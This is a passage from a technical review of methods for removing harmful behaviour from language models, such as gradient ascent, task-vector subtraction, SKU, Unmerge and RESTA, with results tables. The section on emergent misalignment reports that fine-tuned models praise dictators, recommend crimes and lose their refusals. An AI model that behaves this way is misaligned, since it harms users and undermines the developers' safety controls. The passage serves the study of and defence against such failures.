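where τ₁ comes from the task to keep and τ₂ from the task to forget. In each task, one pattern in the input determines the correct label. The similarity of the two patterns, α, runs from −1 for opposite patterns through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. The permitted values of λ depend on α:

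- **Unrelated tasks (α = 0):** any λ of zero or more works, but the possible error on the kept task grows in proportion to λ.
- **Contradictory tasks (α < 0):** λ must be above a small threshold and below a limit of the order of 1/α².
- **Aligned tasks (α > 0):** the theorem does not guarantee success for any amount of subtraction. It covers only tasks that are not too similar, and only when τ₂ is left out or added in a small amount.

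The proof covers a much simpler model than a real language model. It concerns a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with one layer and one attention head, which gives yes-or-no answers. Its inputs contain only a few fixed patterns, and the label depends on which of two opposite patterns appears more often. The starting weights are random. For unrelated tasks, even λ = 0 counts as successful forgetting, because the model never learned the second task. The proof is therefore more informative about when subtraction preserves the task to be kept than about whether it can erase something a model has already learned.

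Experiments with larger models support the idea that subtraction is more selective when the two tasks are less similar. Li and colleagues trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones, with the digit's colour as a clue. When the two tasks were almost unrelated, subtraction at λ = 0.6 reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 50.3%, no better than guessing, and left accuracy on the other at 95.0%. When the colour clue was nearly the same in both tasks, the best choice was not to subtract.

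They also fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book and measured how closely the model could still reproduce each text. The subtraction affected all three books: at λ = 1, the score fell by 37% for the first Harry Potter book, 35% for its sequel and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

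### When harm overlaps with following instructions

A harm vector for a chat model often comes from pairs of harmful requests and obliging answers. Such pairs teach harmful content, but they can also teach the model to do as it is told. Suppose a model has just two weights, one for producing harmful content, at 0.8, and one for following instructions, at 1.0. Harmful fine-tuning raises them by 1.0 and 0.5, so τ = (1.0, 0.5). Subtraction gives

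θ_new = (0.8 − λ, 1.0 − 0.5λ)

| λ | Harmful content | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | −1.2 | 0 |

The model has lost 40% of its instruction-following by the time the harmful weight reaches zero, and all of it at λ = 2. Adjusting λ can't avoid this because λ scales both parts of the vector together. Only changing the vector itself can help, for example by trimming it so that it alters fewer weights. The attack success rate does not measure this loss.

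Researchers disagree about how much overlap real chat models have. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned on mathematics problems mixed with harmful answers. They then took the resulting weight change and removed the directions in which the model's earlier alignment training had moved the weights most. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and harmed mathematical accuracy less, so targeting the alignment directions offered no advantage.

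*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports much cleaner separation. Researchers set selected weights to zero and found that the weights behind different types of harmful answer overlapped heavily with one another but little with those needed for trivia questions. The separation was clearer in models with alignment training than in their pre-trained versions. The two results are compatible, because a set of individual weights can be distinct even when the main directions of a training update are not. Trivia is also an easy test, since recalling a fact has less in common with writing a harmful guide than following detailed instructions does. Neither study subtracted a harm vector, but together they suggest that harmful behaviour is partly separable from other abilities and that a vector from ordinary fine-tuning may not isolate it.

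### Broad and narrow harm vectors

Even a vector that leaves useful abilities alone may remove too little, because its training examples cover only some kinds of harm. In a 2025 study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect from weakened refusals because the model not only agrees to more harmful requests but also misbehaves on subjects far from its training data.

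If narrow training produces a general bad disposition, a few examples might yield a harm vector that works against many kinds of harm. Nadaf found evidence for such a disposition in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, Nadaf compared the model's activations when a prompt described a speaker as reckless with its activations when the same speaker was described as careful. Blocking the directions that separated these activations while fine-tuning the model on harmful data cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the reckless-versus-careful directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have removed more than a shared disposition.

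Editing the weights afterwards was less successful. Nadaf subtracted only the part of the weight change that matched these directions, about 0.3% of the total, and the misalignment remained. Nadaf did not test subtracting the whole harm vector, but the result suggests that the misalignment is hard to isolate within such a vector.

Other evidence points to a narrower effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far test prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. Misbehaviour decreased with distance across 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average correlation of −0.73. The scores came from a model judge whose ratings matched people's only moderately well. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

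They also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice by blocking a direction in its internal activity. Blocking the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but blocking a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. These experiments edited activity rather than weights, but subtracting a harm vector made from the wrong kind of data could conceivably backfire in the same way.

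How far misalignment spreads also depends on details that have little to do with harm. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the length of the training answers largely explained how quickly a misaligned model appeared to recover. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread further from one subject to another on tasks that the original model had learned well.

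Subtracting a harm vector probably also reduces harmful behaviour that its examples don't cover, but has less effect the more that behaviour differs from them. Anyone making a harm vector should therefore collect harmful examples in the formats and subjects the finished model will face, and test that model on kinds of harm the examples leave out.

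## Earlier work on making language models unlearn

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Subtracting a harm vector is one way to do this, but researchers first took up the problem to protect privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a file does not remove what a model has already learned from it. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 lawsuit over the chatbot Iruda, which had produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Retraining a model without the data is the only certain way to remove what it learned, but this is far too expensive for a large language model.

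### Gradient ascent for privacy

Jang and colleagues instead used gradient ascent on the passage to be forgotten. If L(θ) is the usual training error, the sum of −log p over the passage's tokens, each step changes the weights, at a learning rate η, in the direction that raises it:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

The researchers stopped the unlearning once the model could reproduce the passage no better than text it had never trained on. To check this, they counted how often the model's top choice for the next token was correct. They also gave the model openings of every possible length and measured how many ten-token sequences in its continuations matched the rest of the passage. The table shows the results of removing 32 passages, each 200 tokens long, from three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open family of language models.

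| Measure | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token correct | 77.4% → 27.4% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 93.4% → 31.0% |
| Ten-token matches | 30.9% → 1.0% | 67.6% → 1.9% | 70.4% → 1.6% |
| Accuracy on nine ability tests | 43.4% → 39.9% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 52.3% → 51.9% |
| Dialogue score | 9.4 → 2.6 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model forgot the passages and lost almost nothing else. Gradient ascent destroyed the model in the GPT-2 experiment, but that team applied it at full strength to a large collection of toxic comments, whereas Jang and colleagues used a few thousand tokens and a stopping rule. When Jang and colleagues removed 128 passages at once, all three models got much worse, but removing the same 128 in four successive groups of 32 did almost no damage. The damage also depended on the kind of text removed. After ten passes over eight passages,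 the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell by 0.4 points when the passages were company emails and by 4.5 points when they were background sections of patents.

This method suits a request to delete particular text. But nobody can list every harmful answer a model might give, so unlearning harmful behaviour has to generalise from examples.

### Unlearning harmful answers

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) applied gradient ascent to pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. The pairs did not have to come from the model's training data, because they represented a general kind of behaviour. The method was attractive because its data was cheaper to collect than the data for RLHF. RLHF needs people to write or rank good answers, while harmful answers are easy to collect from user reports or by deliberately provoking a model.

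Each training step combines three terms:

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_forget − ε₂∇L_random − ε₃∇L_normal

The numbers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set the weight of each term.

- L_forget is the model's error on the harmful answers with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes those answers less probable. This is gradient ascent.
- L_random is the ordinary error on harmful requests paired with unrelated, harmless answers. It trains the model to respond to a harmful request with grammatical text on another subject.
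- L_normal measures how far the model's token probabilities on ordinary questions have moved from the original's. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

The error on harmful answers was a poor guide to progress. It had passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model kept giving harmful answers until about 1,000 batches. Making one harmful answer unlikely probably leaves many others available. Yao and colleagues also found that the ordinary questions had to be in the same format as the harmful ones, or the model could learn to respond to the format and ignore the content.

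They compared the method with RLHF on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, with 200 prompts per measurement. All the ascent versions in the table include L_normal. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in answers to the harmful requests used in training. The last column is a reward model's average score for answers to ordinary questions, where higher is better.

| Method | Harmful answers, training requests | Harmful answers, new requests | Diversity | Score on ordinary questions |
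|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 0.79 | −3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.80 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.87 | −3.21 |
| Ascent without random answers | 1% | 3% | 0.12 | −3.84 |
| Ascent with random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.83 | −2.98 |
| Ascent with a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.86 | −3.26 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of the full RLHF process. Yao and colleagues concluded that it aligned the model better than RLHF, but this depends on what counts as better. Ascent without random answers had the lowest harmful rate largely because the model produced blanks and repeated characters, which the judge counted as harmless. With random answers, the model did about as well as RLHF. Their harmful rates of 6% and 4% represent 12 and 8 answers out of 200, a difference that chance could easily produce. The team also ran RLHF with mostly default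 settings. *ReLearn*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), criticises unlearning research for measuring forgetting closely but paying too little attention to whether the answers are fluent and relevant.

The last row of the table shows the version most useful for a chatbot, in which the team replaced the random answers with the sentence "I can't assist it." The harmful rate stayed at 1% and 3%, and the model's replies were now sensible. But training on refusals is also the simplest form of safety fine-tuning, so this version combines the two approaches, and the experiment does not show how much the ascent contributed.

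### Why gradient ascent runs away

Fine-tuning on harmful text minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the text. This loss can't fall below zero, but gradient ascent minimises log p, which has no lower limit. Log p is −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −230 when p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so gradient ascent can always lower the loss further by making already improbable text even less probable.

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, prove what follows from this for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. If the learning rate is small enough, fine-tuning lowers the error at every step and the error converges to its best value. Under gradient ascent, by contrast, the gradient never shrinks below a positive constant √C, provided the training examples are not too similar to one another.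 After t steps with learning rate η, the quantity that ascent minimises satisfies

f(θ_t) ≤ f(θ₀) − tηC

and so falls without limit.

The mechanism can be seen in a model with a single score s, where p = σ(s) is the probability of the correct label. The gradient with respect to s has size 1 − p. Fine-tuning pushes p towards 1, so its steps shrink towards zero, while gradient ascent pushes p towards 0, so its steps grow towards their maximum size. Starting from s = 0 with a learning rate of 1, fine-tuning raises s to about 4.6 after a hundred steps and 6.9 after a thousand, while ascent lowers it to about −99 and −999. Subtracting the fine-tuning change at λ = 1 gives scores of about −4.6 and −6.9, so training the harmful copy for too long does little extra damage.

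The proof shows that the *error* of the fine-tuned copy converges, but the weights need not converge, and in the example s keeps slowly increasing. It also does not limit the damage to the edited model, because λ can be arbitrarily large. The proof explains why subtraction is easier to control, but does not show that it is safe for the model's other abilities.

Gradient ascent can also be tamed directly. Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the rejected answer from the DPO loss. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, give its loss for an unwanted answer y as

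loss = −(2/β) log σ( −β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

As the model makes the unwanted answer less probable than the frozen copy π_ref does, this loss approaches zero and the training steps shrink. The model still drifts from its starting point, but exponentially more slowly than under plain gradient ascent.

### Gathering harmful knowledge before subtracting it

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, brought subtraction to the problem that Yao and colleagues had posed. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers made too narrow a harm vector, so they changed how the harmful copy is trained. Their method, Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), works as follows:

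1. Train a copy of the model on harmful requests with their matching harmful answers, as in plain subtraction.
2. In the same training run, also pair each request with several harmful answers to *other* requests. The copy then learns to produce many kinds of harmful text and not just one answer per question.
3. Still in the same run, push the copy's answers to ordinary questions away from the original model's answers.
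4. Subtract the resulting harm vector from the original model at λ = 1.

The third step is puzzling. Liu and colleagues reason that if the copy gets worse at ordinary questions, subtraction will reverse the decline and so protect those answers. But under the straight-line approximation, an edit should preserve ordinary answers best when the harmful copy has left them unchanged. The printed equations are also confusing, because their minus signs, taken literally, would keep the copy close to the original.

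The team used the same harmful and ordinary data as Yao and colleagues and had GPT-4 judge the answers. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, the pre-trained version without safety training:

| Method | Harmful answers, training requests | Harmful answers, new requests | Perplexity, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.8 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 52% | 51% | 15.8 |
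| Plain subtraction | 35% | 39% | 72.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | above 1,000 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 3.5% | 5% | above 1,000 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 |

Plain subtraction did poorly here, leaving more than a third of answers harmful and more than tripling perplexity. In Llama-2-13B, it left 37% of answers harmful but raised perplexity only from 19.5 to 26.4. SKU reduced harmful answers to 3% in both models and did much less damage than gradient ascent.

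Nearly all of the improvement in safety came from the mismatched harmful answers. Removing them raised the harmful rate for Llama-2-7B from 3% to 28.5%. Removing the push away from ordinary answers raised it only to 5.5%, and increased perplexity from 24.9 to 30.5. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a harm vector works best on behaviour its examples cover, and suggests that shuffling the harmful answers among the requests is a simple way to broaden a harm vector.

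Perplexity probably understates how much SKU changes a model's answers. Liu and colleagues also scored how closely each edited model's answers to ordinary questions resembled the original's. The original scored 0.85 and SKU −1.21, although even fine-tuning on harmless data gave −0.85. The SKU model therefore writes fluently but often gives different answers from the original. The study did not test whether those answers were still correct, nor did it test jailbreaks.

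Liu and colleagues' results for gradient ascent conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, who found little loss in performance on ordinary questions in the same Llama model. Yao's team used a reward model to measure this and Liu's used perplexity, and each team was promoting its own method, so it remains unclear how much damage a carefully tuned version would do.

### Facts, skills and harmful answers

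Researchers use "unlearning" for quite different results. A model may forget a fact, such as someone's address, lose a skill, such as reading handwritten digits or planning a chemical synthesis, or simply stop producing harmful text that users request.

Each result needs its own test. To test whether a model has lost a fact, researchers ask about it in various ways, measure the probability the model assigns to the true answer, and ideally compare the model with one trained without the fact. To test whether it has lost a skill, they need new problems that it could solve only by using that skill, because a model may stop reciting its training examples and still have the skill. For harmful answers, they measure the attack success rate, which, as explained earlier, does not show whether the knowledge is gone.

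Yao and colleagues openly aimed only for the last of these. They wanted to change the model's answers to harmful requests, and did not ask whether the model resembled one trained without harmful text. This may be enough for a company that wants a politer chatbot, but it is not enough for a developer who releases the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon, because users can search for a way round the new behaviour.

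Ren and colleagues class task arithmetic among the methods intended to remove knowledge rather than only suppress it, but their survey also collects evidence that many of these methods may work more like suppression. The experiments with toxic text and harmful answers can't show whether subtraction removes knowledge or only suppresses it.

### Subtraction on unlearning benchmarks

Most unlearning benchmarks test whether a model has forgotten facts. TOFU, the best known, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set and then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model knew nothing about them before fine-tuning, so researchers can use a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors as a reference for perfect forgetting.

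Wuerkaixi and colleagues used TOFU to test repeated unlearning, since real deletion requests arrive one after another. They had Phi-1.5 forget four authors in each of five successive rounds. In the table, overlap is the similarity between the model's answers and the true ones for the authors removed in that round. An overlap of about 0.35 counts as forgotten. Utility combines several tests on other material.

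| Method | Overlap, round 1 | Utility, round 1 | Overlap, round 5 | Utility, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on other data | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| NPO, plus training on other data | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SKU | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| ALKN | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

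Plain subtraction was competitive in the first round and held up better than gradient ascent or NPO by the fifth, although the model had still lost more than 40% of its utility. Subtraction also preserved more utility than SKU after five rounds, although SKU had ranked higher on harmful answers. SKU's main advantage was broader coverage of harm, which doesn't help when the aim is to make a model forget four particular people.

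A model with low overlap may still differ from one that never learned the facts. TOFU also includes a statistical test for this difference. Its p-value is near 1 when the two models' outputs look alike and near 0 when they clearly differ. After the first round of plain subtraction, the p-value was 0.0005, so the edited model was still easy to tell from a model trained without those authors.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues trace part of the accumulating damage to overlap between requests. Forgetting the first authors makes the model partly forget the next ones, because the texts are alike, so unlearning those with the same force goes too far. Their method, ALKN, is a refined form of subtraction. It uses easier training targets for material the model has already partly forgotten, and steers each new round towards weights that earlier rounds left alone. Jang and colleagues had also noticed that later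 groups of passages took less training to forget. They avoided most of the damage simply by stopping each round at a fixed level of forgetting instead of after a fixed amount of training, which would have overshot.

MUSE, another benchmark, deals with copyright, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. In a related test on three of the books, Wuerkaixi and colleagues measured how well Llama-2 could still complete general text after three rounds of unlearning. ALKN lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.56, while NPO combined with training on other data lowered it to zero. Reciting a novel is closer to remembering a fact than to having a harmful disposition, so good results on such tests are only indirect evidence about safety.

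### NegMerge and Unmerge

A harm vector contains changes that have little to do with harm, such as those caused by the order of the training examples. *NegMerge* tries to filter these out by fine-tuning several copies of the model with different settings. It averages their task vectors but keeps a weight's change only if all the copies moved that weight in the same direction. For example, if three copies change a weight by +0.10, +0.06 and +0.08, the merged vector contains their average, +0.08. If the changes are +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04, it contains zero because the signs differ. The method also uses copies that a search for good settings would otherwise discard.

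Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, compared NegMerge with plain subtraction and with a new method of their own, on image classifiers. Unmerge needs no separately trained copy. It begins with the whole change from fine-tuning, τ_all, and estimates which part, τ_forget, came from the material to be removed. For each layer it minimises

‖(τ_all − τ_forget)P_forget‖² + a‖τ_forget P_keep‖² + b‖τ_forget‖²

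P_forget picks out the directions that are prominent in the layer's inputs on the unwanted examples, and P_keep does the same for the examples to keep. The first term penalises any unwanted change left behind, the second penalises interference with the kept examples, and the third keeps the edit small. The exact solution multiplies each unwanted direction by 1/(1 + b + ac²), where c ranges from 0 for a direction absent from the kept examples to 1 for one they fully share. With a = 9 and b = 0, the edit includes an unshared direction in full but only a tenth of a fully shared one. The last step is to subtract τ_forget in the usual way.

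The table shows results for removing groups of five classes, such as kinds of tree, from a pre-trained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The final column is the product of three measures of how closely the network matches a model retrained without those classes, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Accuracy, removed classes | Accuracy, kept classes | Accuracy, new images | Match with retraining |
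|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% | 100.0% | 80.5% | 1 |
| Plain subtraction | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% | 0.858 |
| NegMerge | 3.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% | 0.860 |
| Unmerge (best version) | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% | 0.985 |

NegMerge barely improved on plain subtraction here, and over three runs on the tree classes the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs. On a harder set of photographs, NegMerge raised the score more, from 0.789 to 0.816, while the best version of Unmerge reached 0.990. Tang and colleagues attribute Unmerge's advantage to the fact that the vectors the other two methods subtract include directions that the kept classes also need. Agreement between copies does not solve this, because all the copies may change a shared direction in the same way.

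Tang and colleagues also ran a small trial on a language model, removing 20 TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B. Unmerge scored 0.13 in TOFU's statistical test, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the test found no significant difference between the edited model and one retrained without those authors. Utility was 0.630, compared with 0.650 for the retrained model. RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on unwanted material, scored 0.09 with a utility of 0.633. But they tuned Unmerge using the retrained model and left RMU at its default settings. They also needed a λ of 64, so the edit is more like a very large push in a few chosen directions than a reversal of fine-tuning.

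In its basic form, Unmerge failed on the language model. The directions for the authors to be forgotten overlapped almost completely with those for the authors to be kept, and the model lost both at the same rate. The method worked only after the team excluded the 1,024 most important directions for the kept authors. It failed in a similar way on images when the photographs to be forgotten were chosen at random, because they had nothing in common for the method to find. When the request covered half of the photographs of each tree, the model lost its accuracy on both halves. Unmerge therefore removes concepts rather than particular records, which makes it a poor tool for privacy. It could suit safety, where the target is a kind of behaviour, as long as harmful and harmless requests differ enough inside the model.

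### Combining several removals

A developer may discover new harms after release and want to subtract them one at a time. *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this with CLIP, removing five classes of object in succession. It makes every task vector from the same original model and keeps only the largest 30% of each vector's entries. For each weight, it adds up the entries from all requests so far, averages those with the same sign as the total, and drops the others. It then subtracts the result from the original model at λ = 0.7. CATA resolves conflicts between different removals, whereas *NegMerge* compares copies trained for one removal and requires all of them to agree.

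In a mid-sized CLIP model, removing the first class with CATA cut accuracy on it from 64% to zero, where it stayed through the next four removals. When Lin and colleagues used a plain average of the vectors instead, accuracy on the first class was back up to 16% after the fifth removal. Accuracy on the fifth class was still 34% immediately after its own removal, compared with 2% under CATA. The plain average did less harm to the kept classes, where accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 54.3% for CATA and 59.4% for the original model.

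Lin and colleagues attribute the return of the first class to conflicting signs, but dilution could explain much of it. A plain average of five vectors reduces each to a fifth of its strength, whereas CATA divides only by the number of entries that agree, which is often one or two. Testing the plain average with a larger λ would have distinguished between the two explanations. The question is still open for harm vectors, because the experiment did not test language models or harmful behaviour, and vectors for fraud and malware are likely to share far more than vectors for two kinds of object.

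## Restoring safety to a model weakened by fine-tuning

A developer whose customised model no longer refuses harmful requests can train it further on safety examples. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that this training worked about equally well on models weakened by several common forms of fine-tuning, but sometimes made models weakened by DPO or (IA)³ even less safe. The results also depended on the safety data, and one popular dataset had only a limited effect.

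Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried subtraction instead. Their method, RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic), makes a harm vector from the original chat model and subtracts it from the customised one. The same vector can repair many models fine-tuned from that original without further training.

### How RESTA makes its vector

Bhardwaj and colleagues worked with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's chat model with seven billion weights. The method has five steps:

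1. Fine-tune a copy of the chat model on Alpaca, which weakens its refusals.
2. Put harmful questions to this copy, have GPT-4 judge the answers, and pick 100 questions with unsafe answers, spread across different kinds of harm.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the chat model on 100 harmful question-answer pairs built from these. It ends up with weights θ_harm.
4. Subtract θ_harm from the chat model's own weights, θ_start. The team calls the result the safety vector, δ.
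5. Multiply δ by a number, γ, and add it to the weights of the customised model, θ.

Adding this safety vector is the same operation as subtracting a harm vector. With τ = θ_harm − θ_start as before,

δ = θ_start − θ_harm = −τ

θ_new = θ + γδ = θ − γτ

So γ is the scaling coefficient, λ. The paper uses the letter λ for something else, the amount of safety that fine-tuning destroyed. If c stands for that amount, the paper's assumption is that

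θ = θ_ideal + cτ

where θ_ideal is a model that learned the new task and stayed safe. Subtraction then gives θ_ideal + (c − λ)τ. If c is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the repaired model still carries 0.3 of the harm vector, and a λ above 0.8 would overshoot. The equation assumes that ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety by moving the weights along the harm vector. If training on coding exercises, say, weakens refusals in some other way, no value of λ will recover θ_ideal.

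The safety vector can be made by comparing the chat model with a copy trained on harmful answers. The copy stays helpful and loses mainly its safety, so the difference between the two should mostly be about safety. Comparing the chat model with the version that existed before its safety training would capture helpfulness as well, because RLHF and DPO usually teach the two together.

### Results on ten weakened models

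The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets: the English, Chinese and Hindi versions of Alpaca, a set of coding instructions, and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They used each dataset once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, producing ten models. They made one harm vector for the LoRA models and another for the fully fine-tuned ones, then subtracted the matching vector from each model at λ = 0.5.

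The main test used CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions written for the purpose. It covers 11 categories taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, each with five kinds of harm and ten questions per kind. The questions range from making explosives to exploiting tax loopholes in retirement, so an answer that counts as unsafe is not always dangerous. GPT-4 judged the answers, but its content filter blocked some of them. These were excluded, so the results may leave out some of the worst answers.

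The table gives the share of unsafe answers before and after subtraction. The original chat model scored 2.18%.

| Fine-tuning data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Alpaca | 36.0% → 15.0% | 28.9% → 7.1% |
| Hindi Alpaca | 21.2% → 6.2% | 8.0% → 1.3% |
| English Alpaca | 33.2% → 13.5% | 34.0% → 9.4% |
| Coding | 46.4% → 20.9% | 27.0% → 3.9% |
| Mathematics | 31.1% → 10.5% | 12.9% → 1.8% |
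| Average | 33.57% → 13.22% | 22.16% → 4.68% |

Subtraction reversed about 65% of the average increase in unsafe answers with LoRA and 87% with full fine-tuning. All ten models improved, but the coding model trained with LoRA still gave unsafe answers almost ten times as often as the original.

The 100 questions used to build the harm vector came from CATQA, so nearly a fifth of the test overlapped with the training data, which may have skewed these figures. The team therefore also used three outside benchmarks of about 200 questions each. The original model scored about 1.5% on all three.

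| Benchmark | LoRA, average | Full fine-tuning, average |
|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQA | 18.2% → 5.9% | 10.6% → 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 29.7% → 10.3% | 16.5% → 3.6% |
| DangerousQA | 7.8% → 2.5% | 5.7% → 0.8% |

HarmfulQA is the best test of whether the overlap inflated the main result, because its 98 topics are separate from CATQA's categories, while the other two benchmarks share some subjects with CATQA. With LoRA, subtraction reversed 74% of the damage on HarmfulQA, more than on CATQA, so the overlap probably did not inflate the main result by much.

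The paper's AdversarialQA and DangerousQA averages for full fine-tuning do not match the individual scores, so the table gives recalculated averages. The error also affects the paper's headline result for full fine-tuning, a drop from 9.2% to 1.5% across the three outside benchmarks. The correct drop is from 10.9% to 2.0%, which does not change the conclusion.

### Other languages and the new skills

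Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated CATQA into Chinese and Vietnamese and tested the models trained on Chinese and English Alpaca. The original model was already less safe in these languages than in English, with 15.3% unsafe answers in Chinese and 10.2% in Vietnamese. LoRA fine-tuning raised the averages to 55.1% and 53.6%, and subtraction lowered them to 37.8% and 27.4%. Subtraction therefore reversed about 60% of the increase in Vietnamese, close to the 63% for the same two models in English, although the harmful questions used to build the vector were all in English. In Chinese it reversed only 44%. For full fine-tuning, subtraction lowered the Vietnamese average from 45.5% to 24.1%. The Chinese results for the fully fine-tuned models after subtraction are identical to the Vietnamese results for LoRA to the second decimal, which is probably a copying error.

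The repair only slightly reduced performance on the tasks the models had just learned. According to the paper, the relative losses were 2.41% with LoRA and 0.47% with full fine-tuning, or about 0.8 and 0.1 points on the tests. The largest drop was in coding with LoRA, from 15.9% to 14.6% of problems solved.

A small drop in score can still matter if fine-tuning brought only a small gain. Anyone who wanted a safe model without the new skill could use the original, so a better measure is the share of the gain that remains after subtraction. With LoRA, fine-tuning raised scores by an average of 4.1 points, and 3.3 points, or about 81%, remained. With full fine-tuning, 99% of the gain remained.

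The chosen λ was also fairly conservative. When the team varied λ for a model trained on Chinese Alpaca, task performance stayed close to its starting level up to λ = 1, while safety rose to about that of the original Llama-2. They checked this on only one dataset, and they did not search widely for better settings because they lacked the money.

### DARE

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to improve RESTA by applying DARE (Drop and Rescale) to the weight change from fine-tuning, θ − θ_start, before subtracting the harm vector. DARE sets each number in the change to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p to make up for the loss. With p = 0.3, the value they used, a change of 0.07 has a 30% chance of becoming 0 and a 70% chance of becoming 0.10, so its average is still 0.07.

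DARE comes from a 2023 study by Yu and colleagues, who found they could delete more than 90% of the changes from fine-tuning and keep most of the new skill. Bhardwaj and colleagues reasoned that the safety vector would have more effect with fewer changes working against safety. They acknowledge that DARE's rescaling might cancel this benefit, because it enlarges the harmful changes that remain.

Adding DARE to RESTA had a small benefit. For LoRA models, it lowered the share of unsafe answers by about one percentage point on average across the four English benchmarks, for example from 13.22% to 12.17% on CATQA. For fully fine-tuned models, CATQA improved from 4.68% to 4.34%, but the other three benchmarks got slightly worse. DARE without RESTA barely changed the average on CATQA. It cut unsafe answers in the Hindi LoRA model from 21.2% to 9.0% but raised them in the coding model from 46.4%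 to 48.4%. DARE's deletions are random, so some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

### RESTA on other models

The experiment used one model with seven billion weights and did not compare subtraction with safety fine-tuning. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *SafeMERGE*, using two Llama and two Qwen chat models. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA, once on GSM8K and once on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. The original harmful data was unavailable, so they made harm vectors from two public datasets and found that λ = 0.5 worked best among the values from 0.1 to 0.5. For safety fine-tuning, they mixed 2,500 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

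The table shows their results averaged over both tasks and both models in each family. The figures for harmful answers are the share of responses that a judge model flagged on DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests.

| Version | Llama, task accuracy | Llama, harmful answers | Qwen, task accuracy | Qwen, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 8.2% | 64.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 64.3% | 23.0% | 76.4% | 23.4% |
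| Fine-tuned, then RESTA | 58.0% | 8.9% | 66.8% | 17.8% |
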